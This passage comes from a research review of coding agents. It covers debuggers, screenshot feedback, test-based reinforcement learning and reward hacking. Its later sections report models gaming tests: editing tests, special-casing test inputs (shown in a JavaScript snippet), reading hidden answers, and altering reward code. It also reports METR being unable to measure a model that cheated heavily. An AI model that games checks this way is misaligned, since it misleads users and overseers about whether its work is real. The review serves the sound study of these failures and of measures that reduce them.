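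A debugger run should therefore be compared with a second shell run. According to the figures in the table, of the 500 tasks, a debugger run with Nemotron solved 18 that a shell run had missed (60.3 − 56.7 = 3.6 points), while a second shell run solved 30 (62.7 − 56.7 = 6.0 points). With GPT-OSS, the debugger run solved about 17 missed tasks and the second shell run 40. A developer making two attempts with these models should use the shell for both rather than switch to the debugger. Pairing a shell run with a run that had both tools did slightly better than two shell runs, by 2.9 points for Nemotron and 1.6 for GPT-OSS, but two runs with both tools did nearly as well as that mixed pair.

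Magnuson and colleagues first ran a pilot study with one run per agent, in which Nemotron did slightly better with the debugger (57.0%) than with the shell (55.6%). They attribute much of the pilot's mixed results to chance. I doubt chance is the whole explanation, because the debugger agents' scores fell in the main study by 7 points for Nemotron and 12 for GPT-OSS, several times the variation between that study's repeated runs. The set-up probably changed as well.

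### Studies in which a debugger helped

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss et al., 2025) is a research environment in which an agent can use the pdb debugger while it repairs code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37.2% of SWE-bench Lite tasks without the debugger and 48.4% with it, according to a summary by Willison (2025). It did best, at 52.1%, when the debugger became available only after its fifth attempt to rewrite the code. In its review of earlier work, *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock et al., 2026) notes that access to pdb lowered the success rates of two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

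This 11-point gain is much larger than the one Magnuson and colleagues found for agents with a shell, possibly because the agents started with different tools. Yuan and colleagues describe adding pdb to a loop in which the agent rewrites code and reads the resulting errors. Because pdb can also run any Python code inside a paused program, some of the gain may come from the ability to run arbitrary code, which a shell would also have given the agent.

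InspectCoder uses one agent to operate the debugger and another to write the repair. On two collections of faulty programs written by language models, its repair rate was 5% and 60% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest alternative. It also solved 33 tasks that none of four older systems without a live debugger solved. Magnuson and colleagues point out that each system had only one run, so the four older systems might have solved some of the 33 on another run.

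Garg and Huang also use a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions, tools and context. The main agent sends it a failing test and a plain-language question, such as why a variable has a certain value. The subagent runs the debugger and returns an answer with the values it found. Adding the subagent raised success by more than 20% in relative terms for some models, and let GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 match or beat the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

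When Garg and Huang gave the debugger's tools directly to the main agent, it hardly used them. In Magnuson and colleagues' test on Java programs, direct access made no difference for two of the three models and lowered the third's success rate. The subagent may help partly because the main agent's instructions strongly encourage it to ask questions before editing. Magnuson and colleagues tried two subagent designs in their pilot study, and both scored below the plain shell with both models. Those were also single runs, so they are weak evidence against the approach.

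### Is the obstacle the tool or a lack of practice?

Debuggers suit people better than language models in at least one respect, because a person can move to the next line by pressing a key, while an agent needs a new response from the model for every command. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given plain pdb, Python's built-in debugger, to investigate a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A function was returning a wrong table of true and false values without crashing. After 29 exchanges with the debugger and no clear progress, the agent gave up on it and wrote a script instead.

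Xiang and colleagues then built an interface that reports on a whole function call in a single response, listing the values that went into the function, each line that ran, the changes it made and the value that came out. In their illustration of the same bug, the agent first looks at a map of which functions called which, and sees that one function received correct data but returned a wrong table. It then sets a breakpoint that pauses only for that case and finds a line that fills part of the table with ones instead of the correct values. Adding this interface to two existing agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%. One of those agents, mini-SWE-agent, otherwise works entirely through a shell, so this is some of the best evidence that a debugger can help an agent that already has a shell.

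InspectCoder's results also suggest that the interface matters. Daxerer and colleagues report that InspectCoder's repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7% when the agent used pdb directly, without the software that normally tracks the session. Garg and Huang had a similar problem when they gave their subagent separate tools for building the project, launching the test and attaching the debugger. The tools often failed or timed out, so the researchers combined them into one.

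But practice seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues argue that models have seen few examples of agents using debuggers, so they put worked examples in the prompt. In *SWE-PDB*, Liu, Hu and Xia (2026) trained models to use pdb. Magnuson and colleagues report that these models rarely inspected a program's state before training, and that training improved their use of the debugger and their success rate. Models may also have had far more practice with the shell. NVIDIA lists SWE-bench Verified among the public sources for Nemotron's agent training data, so some of that model's skill with a shell may come from the tasks in the test.

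I think both explanations are partly right. Better interfaces helped models that had no extra training, so lack of practice can't be the only obstacle, but *SWE-PDB* suggests that it is one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give one model equal training with a shell and with a debugger and then compare its performance with each, which none of these studies did.

### What stronger models do when they can choose

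Daxerer and colleagues put 610 one-line faults into short solutions to programming puzzles. They also rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that changed its appearance but not its behaviour, to make it harder for models to rely on memory. Agents then had to name the faulty line. In the first condition, they could only read the program. In the second, they could also run scripts and use a debugger, and in the third, they were told to use these tools. The table gives the percentage of faults found in the rewritten programs.

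| Model | Reading only | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Reading the code was enough in almost every case. The harder rewrites restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives. In about 70% of the new mistakes that Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made on these rewrites, the model blamed one of the double-negated conditions. Encouraging the agents to use the tools removed most of these errors, but they then used 15 to 27 times as many tokens.

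When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran a short script instead, and Luna 6 usually ran nothing. They still got most or all of the benefit, since encouragement added at most 0.6 points. The original programs were mostly under 25 lines and came with exact descriptions of what they should do, so these results may not apply to a bug like the one in Faker, where the cause lay deep in a large library.

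### Different tools with similar success rates

If an agent can get the same information in several ways, the choice of tool may affect the cost of a repair more than its success. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, found this when they gave Claude Code and Codex three sets of tools: the agent's normal set, a shell and file-reading tools without dedicated editing tools, and a single tool that ran Python or shell code in a session that stayed open. Each agent attempted 100 code repairs and 93 calculation and data-processing tasks three times with each set.

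Success rates differed by less than three points between the tool sets, and none of the main differences was statistically significant. But compared with the cheaper of the other two sets, the single tool reduced Claude Code's costs by 24.6% on the calculation tasks and Codex's by 19.9% on the repairs. Codex saved money by combining several searches in one script and printing less of their output.

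Claude Code's repairs, by contrast, cost 14.4% more with the single tool, although this difference could be due to chance. Without an editing tool, it had to write a script for every file change, and its output grew by 40%. Most of the extra cost came from tasks that it failed to solve reliably with at least one of the three tool sets. On the tasks it solved with all three, repairs cost only 4.1% more.

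## What does an agent gain from seeing what its code displays?

Seeing the rendered result usually improves an agent's work modestly. In the comparisons that best isolate its effect, visual feedback raised scores for correct content or function by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points. Screenshots alone mostly improve how a program looks, and agents also need to operate the program to find out whether it works. An agent can often get the same fact from either the shell or the debugger, since both return text, but a screenshot can reveal a fault that the agent didn't think to check for.

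### How the visual loop works

In the shop example, the harness starts the site, opens the cart page in a browser and adds a screenshot to the model's prompt. The model compares the screenshot with the user's request, or with a design picture if the user supplied one. It then edits the code, and the harness captures the page again. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) covers 150 systems that write software from pictures, and distinguishes current systems from earlier ones by this loop.

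An agent could find the covered checkout button without an image by getting the positions of the button and the banner from the browser and calculating whether they overlap, but it would have to suspect an overlap first. A screenshot shows the banner over the button even if the agent only meant to check the total. It also shows a clipped word, or a blank space where the text is white on a white background.

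A single screenshot can't show whether a checkout button works or whether a banner slides away after two seconds, so some systems take several. The training method in *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) captures each page three times, about a second apart. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RILA, an agent for interactive web pages. RILA replays a sequence of clicks, typing and scrolling in a real browser and captures the page after each successful action. If an action fails, it skips the rest, since later actions may depend on the failed one. For example, a customer has to open the cart to reach the checkout.

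### Drawing without looking

A strong model can often work out what its code will display. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write JavaScript programs that drew pictures for 200 written requests, ranging from diagrams to photographic scenes. The agent always received the results of running its code, but it saw the picture after each round of drawing in only one of the two conditions. A vision model (a language model that accepts images) then answered a checklist of questions about each result, such as whether it contained the right number of objects. The pictures passed 83.0% of the checks when the agent could not see them and 85.6% when it could.

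Visual feedback therefore removed about 15% of the failures that remained. The checklist only measures whether the requested content is present, so the effect on how natural a picture looks could be larger or smaller. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agent four times the revision budget, its score rose only to 86.8%, and a vision model preferred the longer run's pictures just 50.5% of the time, counting ties as half. An agent may see that a face looks wrong and still be unable to draw a better one with lines and gradients.

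Another of their experiments suggests why the blind agent did so well. The agent rebuilt 200 images as SVG, a text format for drawings, and answered a question about each one. It answered 69.0% correctly when it read its own SVG code and 65.0% when it saw the picture the code produced. The difference is only eight questions, but it suggests that a picture isn't always easier for a model to interpret than the code behind it.

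### Programs that people click

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested visual feedback on desktop programs. In each of the 984 tasks, an agent received pictures of a real Linux application and a written instruction, and had to write a working copy. A grading script then clicked buttons, filled in fields and checked the colours and layout. A task counted as resolved only if the copy passed every step of the script, about nine on average.

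In Liu and colleagues' system, VF-Coder, one agent plans the work, one operates the program by looking at screenshots, and one repairs the code. All three use Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the results as the researchers added each kind of feedback. The visual score, from 0 to 1, measures similarity to the original application.

| Feedback | Tasks resolved (%) | Visual score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
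| None (a single response) | 21.68 | 0.428 | $0.015 |
| Text only | 24.79 | 0.519 | $0.135 |
| An agent also operates the program and describes faults | 27.64 | 0.539 | $0.196 |
| The repairing agent also gets a screenshot of the fault | 28.29 | 0.558 | $0.206 |

The text-only version accounted for almost half of the total improvement. It reduced the share of programs that failed to start from 25.2% to 3.25%, and an error message is enough for most such faults. Operating the program added 2.85 points. The screenshot of the fault added only 0.65 points, or about six tasks, because the repairing agent already had a written description, but it improved the visual score more.

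These differences are small, and chance may account for some of them. The 2.85-point gain would have a standard error of about 2 points if the results were independent, but the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions attempted the same tasks. The paper's finer breakdown is less reliable, because the figures for components, colours and clicks in the third row of the table match those for Cursor, a different agent, which suggests a copying mistake.

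Kimi's commercial agent also debugs programs from screenshots. Liu and colleagues tested it manually on 80 of the applications. It resolved 15, while its model alone resolved 13 and VF-Coder with the same model resolved 20.

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how looking at a site differs from clicking through it. Its agent builds websites from written requests. After each edit, the harness takes a screenshot of the landing page, and a vision model scores its appearance and suggests changes. Once the page looks good enough, another agent clicks through the site to test its functions. Lu and colleagues added these parts one at a time, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the code. They measured accuracy as the percentage of 647 functional tests that the sites passed, with half credit for partial success.

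| Feedback and selection | Accuracy (%) | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from running the code | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| Plus screenshots | 46.6 | 3.6 |
| Plus an agent that clicks | 49.9 | 3.4 |
| Plus a return to an earlier version after repeated errors | 51.2 | 3.7 |
| Plus submission of the best version instead of the last | 52.6 | 3.8 |

Screenshots made the sites look much better but hardly changed whether they worked. Clicking improved function by 3.3 points and slightly worsened appearance, probably because some functional repairs damaged the layout. The methods in the last two rows use the existing scores, rather than a new kind of feedback, to discard bad edits. Together they added almost as much accuracy as clicking did.

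The gain probably doesn't come from the agent learning what its grader tends to pass, even though the same vision model supplied the feedback and graded the functional tests. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o for the feedback instead, accuracy was 52.1%, nearly the same.

### Copying a page from a picture or video

An agent reproducing an existing design needs to look closely at both the original and its own work. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents short videos of 124 animated web pages, along with the images and icons those pages used, and had them write pages that looked and moved the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on seven of the eight measures when it ran as an agent in Codex than when it wrote the page in a single response.

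Zhang, Li and colleagues read Codex's trajectories and found that it often shrank the video's frames and tiled them, sometimes nine to an image, which could hide small details. When they told it to inspect each frame at full size as well, its scores rose by 7.3% to 22.0% on measures of static appearance and by 11.6% to 15.6% on measures of animation. They then gave it a tool to record its own page as a video, so that it could compare the two videos. This raised the animation scores by a further 4.0% to 7.0%, while the static scores changed by between −0.3% and 2.5%.

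These appear to be relative changes, and the starting scores were low. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.36 out of 1 for the position of moving parts, so a 7% gain would be only 0.025. Recording the page mainly helped with motion, which is hard to judge from code, but studying the original properly helped more. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote their instruction about frames after seeing Codex's mistakes on the same benchmark, so they treat the experiment as a diagnosis of what held Codex back and don't claim the same gains elsewhere.

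How the harness presents a visual difference may also matter. In *LiveWorkspace*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 reproduce web pages from screenshots. With a single response, it scored 91.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines text, position, colour and overall similarity. With extra model calls and up to three rounds of repair from screenshots, it scored 91.8. Their system measures the positions, colours and spacing in the target and in the agent's page, and lists the differences. It scored 93.6 with the same number of calls.

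A list such as "the button is 40 pixels too low" gives the agent a specific edit to make, whereas with two images it has to find and estimate the error itself. But much of the gain seems to come from reading the original more accurately, as with Codex and the video frames, and this may matter more than better repair feedback. On a sample of 50 pages, the measured description of the target put the system 3.4 points ahead before any repairs.

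RILA adds clicks to this kind of task. Guo and colleagues tested it on 113 tasks in which an agent reproduced a page and its behaviour from a video of someone using the page. A second model, the critic, examined the replayed actions and screenshots and recommended repairs. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 40.4 in a single response and 50.3 after three rounds with the far larger Kimi K2.6 as the critic.

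Only part of that gain came from the browser. The final score was still 47.1 when the critic could not see what happened in the browser and the harness did not use the replay to choose between versions. The rest of the gain depended on two uses of the replay. Showing the critic what happened in the browser raised the appearance score by 3.7 points and the function score by only 0.5. Using the replay to keep the best version so far raised the function score by 2.4 points. The clicks therefore seem to have helped mainly by stopping the agent from building on an edit that had broken something.

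RILA also had an advantage that it wouldn't have if someone asked for a new page in words, with no sequence of actions to replay. It took its actions from the reference video, and the benchmark scores functionality by replaying the reference actions. The harness therefore chose between versions using much the same clicks that determined the final score.

### Why the gains differ

How much an agent gains from seeing what its code displays depends mostly on the type of fault. Text feedback reveals that a program won't start and a screenshot reveals a misplaced banner, but the agent has to click a button to find out that it does nothing. An agent that already has error messages will gain little from an image if most of its remaining faults are broken functions. This would explain why screenshots raised accuracy by only 0.7 points in Lu and colleagues' study.

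The coding model's strength has a less predictable effect. With the same critic, RILA raised Kimi K2.6's score by 10.2 points and GPT-5.5's by 7.3, though the two had started level. The much weaker Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.9. The critic's ability had a clearer effect, since an image of a broken page helps only if some model in the loop can tell what is wrong with it. Qwen3.5-9B reached 50.3 with advice from Kimi K2.6, but only 45.1 with advice from a fine-tuned version of itself.

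The scores also measure different things. Zhou and colleagues gave credit for each item on a checklist, so an agent that noticed a missing object and added it scored higher. In Liu and colleagues' test, an agent that fixed one of two faults got no credit, because every step had to pass. The gains of 2.6 points on the first measure and 2.85 on the second therefore don't represent similar amounts of improvement.

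### When a vision model's opinion becomes the reward

Developers can also use these visual judgements to train models, which is useful for web pages because conventional unit tests can't check whether a layout looks right. The risk is reward hacking, where a model may learn to make pages that look finished but don't work. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call reward hacking the central obstacle to reinforcement learning in this field, and they find that looking right and working correctly often diverge.

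Lu and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by rewarding both. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, on 500 website requests, with five attempts at each. The reward *r* for each step of an attempt was the sum of the screenshot score and the score from the clicking agent. The training procedure then calculated

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover every step of all five attempts at the same site. A positive *A* makes the code written in that step more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

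Before this stage, the model's accuracy was 38.9%. Training with the screenshot score alone raised it to 40.2%, the clicking score alone to 40.4%, and both together to 45.4%. The screenshot reward alone didn't make the sites work worse, but it helped much more when combined with a test of function. Adding the two scores doesn't fully remove the risk, because a high score for appearance can still offset a low one for function.

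Li and colleagues relied more heavily on appearance in ReLook, where a vision model scores three timed screenshots. The reward is zero if any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page failed to load, so a model can't earn points for plausible code that displays nothing. The screenshots can't reveal a button that looks right but does nothing when pressed, because the harness only waits between screenshots.

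They also trained two small models with the visual score but without the zero-reward rule or the rounds of revision. Qwen2.5-7B's visual score rose from 21.6 to 24.9 out of 100, while its pass rate on a separate set of unit tests fell from 65.0% to 63.25%. Qwen may have learned to improve appearance at the expense of function, or the drop may be chance, since Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate rose from 57.5% to 61.75% under the same training. With the full method, Qwen's pass rate rose to 67.5%.

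The researchers did see clear reward hacking in another part of the training. When they penalised revisions that made a page worse, the model revised less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that discards any revision that doesn't improve the score.

Some of the benefit remained when the model no longer had screenshots of its pages. The trained Qwen model scored 27.9 with the vision model's help and 25.4 when it revised its code without screenshots, compared with 21.6 before training. Working without screenshots also cut the average time per request from 123 seconds to 18.

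### What a screenshot is worth to a reviewer

A person can check a screenshot much faster than a code change. If an agent attaches a screenshot of the repaired cart, the shop's owner can see in a few seconds that the total is £8 and that nothing covers the button, even if they can't read JavaScript. They may also notice something that no test checks, such as a misspelt product name.

People can make reasonable comparisons from recordings. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, five annotators with experience in web development watched recordings of two generated pages alongside the original and chose the one closer to it. Their preferences ranked the models in nearly the same order as the automatic scores did, but they found motion harder to judge. For the weaker models, the share of ties was 12–20% for static appearance and 30–40% for animation. The annotators also had an original to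 compare against, which a reviewer of a new feature usually doesn't have.

None of these studies tested whether people catch more faults when an agent attaches screenshots to its work. Screenshots might not help, because the agent may choose which page to show, at what window size and with which products in the cart. A screenshot of a cart with one mug would show the right total even before the repair. The screenshot might also come from an earlier version of the code than the one the agent submits.

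A recording of the whole purchase is better evidence because it shows the mug going into the cart twice and what happens when the customer presses the button. The evidence is stronger still if the harness makes the recording by running a fixed list of actions, because the agent then can't leave out an awkward step. RILA's replay works roughly like this. It records whether each action succeeded and saves an image of the result, so a reviewer could go straight to the step that failed.

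Even a complete recording shows only what appeared on the screen. An agent could repair the cart by converting the quantities to numbers, or it could write "£8" directly into the page. Both versions would look identical in a recording of someone buying two mugs, but the second would charge the wrong amount for three. The reviewer has to try another quantity or read the code to tell them apart.

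## What do agents learn when passing tests is the reward?

Rewarding a model for passing tests makes it much better at repairing software, but can also teach it to pass the tests without fixing the software. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), a model's resolve rate rose from about 23% to 42% during this kind of training. It is harder to say how much the training contributes to cheating, because the studies below measured cheating only after training.

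### How a pass changes the model

Jain helped build that system, DeepSWE. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and 4,500 repair tasks from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified. The model made eight attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the project. The harness then ran the task's tests on the final code and gave the attempt a reward of 1 if they all passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The model got no partial credit for finding the right file and saw no examples from a stronger model.

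The training procedure compares attempts at the same task. The usual version uses the formula from the previous section, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is an attempt's reward. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is

√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.43.

Each passing attempt therefore gets *A* = 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the six failing attempts less likely.

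If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so *A* is zero for each attempt and the weights don't change. This wastes a lot of computing on hard tasks. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all eight about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time. When DeepSWE's developers tried two other collections of tasks, the model often failed every attempt at a task and improved little.

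They also left out the division by the standard deviation because it distorts the balance between easy and hard tasks. With the division, a single pass among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each of four passes among eight gets +1.00. Without it, the values are +0.875 and +0.5, so the rare pass still counts for more, but by a smaller factor.

A more serious problem is that every step of an attempt gets the same credit. An agent might fix the bug early and then make pointless changes until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the pointless changes along with the fix. DeepSWE's developers blamed accidental passes for reward collapse during training. They therefore ignored any attempt that reached a limit on length, steps or time, so that the model learned only from work it had chosen to submit. In a test on a smaller model, the reward collapsed without this rule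 and kept rising with it. Jain points out that this test tracked the reward during training, not the model's score on SWE-bench.

The full training took 200 rounds of 512 attempts each, over six days on 64 graphics processors. The finished model solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt and 71.0% in at least one of sixteen attempts. The same training brought only marginal gains when the starting model, Qwen3-32B, had its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

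### Learning from recordings instead

Running hundreds of projects at once is expensive, and many projects are too hard to install automatically. Ludwig and colleagues avoided these problems for most of their training by having models imitate recordings of a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The first stage, SWE-Zero, used 300,000 recordings in which the larger model couldn't run the project's code. The second stage, SWE-Hero, used 13,000 recordings in which it could run the code.

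Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 57.5% of SWE-bench Verified after the first stage and 62.2% after the second. When they skipped the first stage, it reached only 55.7%. When the finished model couldn't run code, it scored 57.7%, nearly the same as after the first stage. The second stage therefore seems to have taught the model to use test results, without improving the repairs it could write by reading alone.

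These scores are much higher than DeepSWE's, but they don't show that imitation works better than reward. Ludwig and colleagues' model had a far stronger teacher, which had also learned from running code. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen3-Coder among the models trained with execution feedback. Imitation does remove the direct incentive to pass tests by any means. Ludwig and colleagues even kept second-stage recordings of failed repairs.

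To show that agents can learn without execution, Ludwig and colleagues also measured how well existing open-weight models perform without feedback from running code. MiniMax-M2.5 did best, solving 69.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | Without execution (%) | With execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9 | 71.3 |
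| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7 | 62.2 |

The first three models gained 10 to 14 points from execution, far more than the 1.25 points that Lin and colleagues found for commercial agents on the same kind of task. Some models may rely on execution more than others. Ludwig and colleagues' ban was also stricter, since it covered all use of Python. Part of the loss under the ban may come from disrupted habits. Ludwig and colleagues warn that a model that tries to run code despite the ban can get stuck in an endless loop. SWE-Hero-32B, which had practised working without execution, lost only 4.5 points.

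### A learned judge as the reward

Shum and colleagues kept the reward but tried to make it more informative. A pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a nearly correct repair from a hopeless one, and the tests themselves may be too narrow or have little to do with the bug. Their model, SWE-RM, reads the full record of an attempt and predicts, "yes" or "no", whether the attempt resolved the problem. The score *s* is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it lies between 0 and 1.

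The researchers added this score to the test result. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 + *s*, one that finished but failed earned *s*, and one that never finished earned *s* − 0.5. A failed attempt could therefore never earn more than a successful one. But eight failed attempts would usually earn eight different rewards, so the model could learn from them, which it couldn't do from test results alone.

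A model trained with a reward that combined tests and the judge solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. A model trained with the judge alone improved quickly at first but ended up weaker than the one trained with both. Shum and colleagues trained the judge on attempts that they had labelled by running tests, so it isn't an independent check on the tests. If those tests missed a type of fault, the judge probably learned to miss it too.

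A bad judge can do more damage to training than a coarse test. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts, which improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the judges as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. To pick the best attempt, a judge only has to score a correct one highest, but training uses every score. The failed judge often gave high scores to wrong repairs and low scores to right ones. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its scores didn't match the actual chance of success. On Terminal-Bench, a set of shell tasks, a model trained with a poorly calibrated judge scored 15.0%, while the model trained on tests scored 30.0%.

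### Choosing the best of several attempts

Tests and judges can also improve results without further training, by choosing which of several attempts to submit. Jain reports an agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. With 26 attempts per task, it produced at least one correct repair for 64.4% of them, so a perfect selector would have added 30 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues compared two methods of choosing among candidate repairs. In the execution-based method, a separate agent wrote ten new tests for each task. The selector excluded any repair that broke more of the project's existing tests than the others did, then chose the one that passed the most new tests. The execution-free method used a judge like SWE-RM. Selecting with tests raised the result to 43.7%, and selecting with the judge raised it to 42.8%. Adding the two scores together raised it to 51.0%.

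The combination worked well because the selectors have different weaknesses. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could separate a correct repair from an incorrect one. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct repair. As a result, several repairs often tied for first place, and the judge's fractional scores could break the tie.

Jain argues that the judge's weakness is that the agent's commentary can sway it, for example when the agent says its fix works. The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers trained a judge without the agent's reasoning, its selections got slightly worse (41.4%, down from 42.8%). The judge was clearly using the commentary, but if the commentary had mostly misled it, removing it should have helped.

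### Passing the test without fixing the program

In the shop example, the test expects two £4 mugs to cost £8, but the cart reads the quantity as "11" and charges £44. An agent that wants the test to pass could convert the quantities to numbers, or it could write this:

```
function lineTotal(item) {
  if (item.name === "mug" && item.quantity === "11") return 8;
  return item.price * item.quantity;
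}
```

The second line checks for the situation in the test and returns the expected answer. A customer who adds three mugs one at a time still pays £444, and a café that orders eleven at once now pays £8. But the test passes, so the attempt earns a reward of 1. If two of eight attempts pass and this is one of them, it gets the same +1.73 as a genuine fix, and the model becomes more likely to write code like this again. This is reward hacking, and it resembles the pages in the previous section that looked finished but didn't work.

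*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat to pass tests. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles, with tests changed to contradict the written description. Some tasks had one wrong expected answer, and others had two tests that required different results. The instructions told the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the description will fail, so nearly every pass is a sign of cheating.

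GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks whose tests included one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. It passed 54% of the repair tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50%. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used a wider range of methods, including writing code to recognise a particular test. These models all date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

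Execution feedback increased both honest success and cheating. When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success on the ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. The increase in cheating matters less in practice because most real tests don't contradict the request. But when a test is faulty, an agent that can keep trying is more likely to write code that passes it by reproducing the error.

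Rewards for passing tests are a plausible cause of the cheating, but none of this shows that they caused it. Zhong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which models trained on simple tasks with exploitable rewards went on to exploit rewards in more complex tasks. Some altered the code that calculated their reward.

### When cheating makes a model impossible to measure

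METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a prohibited strategy. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some attempts, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

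METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

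The choice also determines how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

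### Passing honestly but not well enough

A repair can pass its tests without cheating and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 repairs by five models. The repairs covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

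Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

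The maintainers rejected some repairs because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs broke a different part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. Tests seem to reject good repairs much less often than they pass bad ones. METR had the maintainers review repairs that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a repair on only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that its model had repeatedly failed.

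The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The agents also couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as human developers normally can, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But a reward based only on tests does not favor readable code or code that follows a project's conventions, because a repair that passes the tests earns the same reward in training even if a maintainer would reject it for its style.

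### What reduces cheating

Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to reduce cheating. They compared looser instructions with stricter ones that told the model to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code to fit the test. They also tried ending the session as soon as the model flagged a task for human attention. The table shows cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

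| Change | Model and task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, repairs | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and flag the task | GPT-5, repairs | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and flag the task | o3, repairs | 49 | 12 |

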